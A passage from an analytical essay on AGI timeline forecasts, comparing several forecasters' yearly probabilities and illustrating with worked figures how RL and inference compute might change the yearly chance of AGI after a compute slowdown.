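| Nesov, around early 2026 | AGI | 10% (to 2032) | notably lower |
| Lifland, December 2025 | Automated Coder | 11% (mid-2027 to mid-2032) | 3% (to 2085) |
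| Halstead, summer 2026 | Automated Coder | 23% (to January 2030) | 13% (to January 2035) |
| Kokotajlo, as given by Ord in March 2026 | Top-expert level | 15% (2029–2032) | 10% (2033–2036) |
| Edelman, September 2025 | All cognitive tasks, at human cost | 8% (2027–2035) | 14–21% (to 2045 or 2050) |
| Ord, March 2026 | Transformative AI | 4% (to 2031) | 6–7% (to 2038), then under 2% |

The forecasts are for different milestones, so the change within each row is more informative than the difference between rows. They also make different assumptions about policy. Since its summer update, the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if AI advanced as fast as is technically feasible. Nesov includes the possibility of a lasting ban or pause, which he thinks becomes more likely if AGI has not arrived by 2035–2045. That possibility explains part of the later fall in his yearly chance.

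A yearly chance of AGI can also fall without any slowdown, because each year without AGI is evidence that AGI is hard to build. Suppose a forecaster thinks the yearly chance is equally likely to be a constant 15% or a constant 2%. The forecaster's overall chance for the first year is then 8.5%. After ten years without AGI, the 2% possibility is about four times as likely as the 15% one, and the overall chance is only 4.5%, even though progress didn't slow in either case.

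This effect is probably large in forecasts with very long tails, such as Lifland's and Ord's, so their falling yearly chances are weak evidence of how much compute matters. To isolate the effect of the compute slowdown, a forecaster would have to run the same model with and without it and publish both results.

### Shared evidence behind the forecasts

These forecasts are judgements, and many rest on the same few inputs. The AI Futures Project and METR both use METR's time horizons, though Kwa deliberately left them out of his simpler model. He took near-term compute growth from Epoch AI's estimates and later growth from the AI Futures Model. Kokotajlo partly deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt when estimating how fast AI's help to programmers is growing. Patel reproduced Todd's probability curve, saying it roughly matched his own uncertainty. Treating all these forecasts as independent would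 count some evidence several times.

The AI Futures Project's three methods gave similar dates in the summer of 2026, and Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident as a result. But the same people chose the settings for all three methods, and they acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. The methods also used the same compute projections, so their agreement isn't evidence that those projections are right.

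Small choices can change a forecast greatly. According to METR, one uncertain parameter in the AI Futures Model, which sets whether each doubling of time horizon is easier than the last, could move the date of an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Survey results also depend on the question. In 2023, AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task, but 2116 for machines being able to take over every occupation.

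Wiblin argued in January 2026 that more than half of the previous year's gains might have come from longer reasoning, and that AI was becoming uneconomical. He largely withdrew this argument after Woodruff's analysis of costs. He brought his AGI forecast forward by about a year, and cheaper inference was one of his five reasons. He still expected progress to slow after 2030 unless developers found something new.

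Forecasters may also misjudge progress in subjects where a computer can check the answer. In September 2025, Sevilla and Edelman thought AI would probably do most of the work of solving one famous problem in mathematics or physics by the end of the decade. An OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture eight months later. This is a reason to expect more from RL on checkable tasks, but it is much weaker evidence about progress on the other work AGI requires.

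### Adding RL and inference to the yearly chance

None of these forecasts shows separately how much RL and inference would add, but the earlier formula can give a rough idea. The following figures are an illustration, not a forecast. They start from the case in which algorithms keep improving at their present pace and compute growth falls to 1.4 times a year at the end of 2030, which gives a yearly chance of AGI of 6.1%.

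Suppose customers then use up the whole thirtyfold inference reserve over three years. By the earlier rule of thumb for exchanging inference for training compute, the reserve is equivalent to about one order of magnitude of training compute. Using it raises the yearly chance of AGI by 3.2 percentage points, to 9.3%, during those three years. The yearly chance falls back to 6.1% when the reserve runs out.

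Alternatively, customers could leave the reserve unused and let inference per task grow only as chips get cheaper, by a factor of 1.4 a year. This would add 0.10 orders of magnitude a year and keep the yearly chance of AGI at 7.0%.

RL adds less than inference scaling. If RL compute grows in step with total training compute, it also grows by a factor of 1.4 a year. By Ord's rule, RL compute must grow by twice as many orders of magnitude as inference compute for the same gain, so RL would raise the yearly chance of AGI by only half a percentage point. Even that overstates its effect, because the formula already counts RL as part of training compute.

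| Case | Yearly chance, 2031–2033 | Yearly chance from 2034 | Chance of AGI in 2031–2040 | Chance of AGI in 2031–2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No addition | 6.1% | 6.1% | 47% | 71% |
| RL grows with training compute | 6.5% | 6.5% | 49% | 74% |
| Reserve spent in three years | 9.3% | 6.1% | 52% | 74% |
| Inference per task grows 1.4× a year | 7.0% | 7.0% | 52% | 77% |
| Reserve spent, then growth of 1.4× a year continues | 10.2% | 7.0% | 56% | 79% |

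Spending the reserve delays most of the fall in the yearly chance of AGI by three years, while cheaper chips make the fall slightly smaller. The two have the same effect by 2040, but cheaper chips have the larger effect by 2050. In the last row, cheaper chips also increase inference per task while customers are spending the reserve, which briefly returns the yearly chance to its old 10%.

If algorithms slowed along with compute, the yearly chance of AGI would start at 2.7%. Spending the reserve would raise it to 5.9% for three years, and cheaper chips would hold it at 3.6%. These increases are the same size as before but larger relative to the starting chance.

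The exchange rate between inference and training compute is uncertain. The next table returns to the 6.1% case and varies it.

| Inference that matches 10× the training compute | Yearly chance while spending the reserve | Yearly chance with growth of 1.4× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 15× (the Hex experiments) | 10.1% | 7.3% |
| 32× (the rule of thumb) | 9.3% | 7.0% |
| 100× | 8.5% | 6.8% |
| 1,000× | 7.7% | 6.5% |

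For the hardest tasks, there may be no workable exchange rate. One of the AI Futures Model's developers pointed out that GPT-4o levels off at tasks of about ten minutes on METR's charts, however many tokens it uses, while GPT-5 exceeds two hours. If AGI depends mainly on the hardest tasks, even the last row is too optimistic.

Inference could contribute more if it were used as research labour. Suppose it increased that labour a thousandfold, as Edelman described, and each tenfold increase eventually made algorithms 4.3 times as efficient, as in the earlier estimate. Algorithms would then become about 80 times as efficient. This gain of 1.9 orders of magnitude is nearly twice the value of the thirtyfold reserve, but it would also end once algorithms had caught up with the larger workforce, and it would need many of the same chips.

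If customers took ten years to use up the thirtyfold reserve, the yearly chance of AGI would stay at 7.0% until the end of 2040 and then fall to 6.1%. Until then, nobody could tell this one-off gain from lasting growth by the yearly chance alone.

Customers might also use up the reserve before the slowdown begins. If they did so in 2027–2029, the yearly chance of AGI would be 13.2% in those years, 10% in 2030 and 6.1% from 2031. The total chance between 2027 and 2040 would be 68–69%, almost the same as if they waited until 2031–2033. But the yearly chance would fall by more than half between 2029 and 2031, so using the reserve early would make the slowdown steeper.
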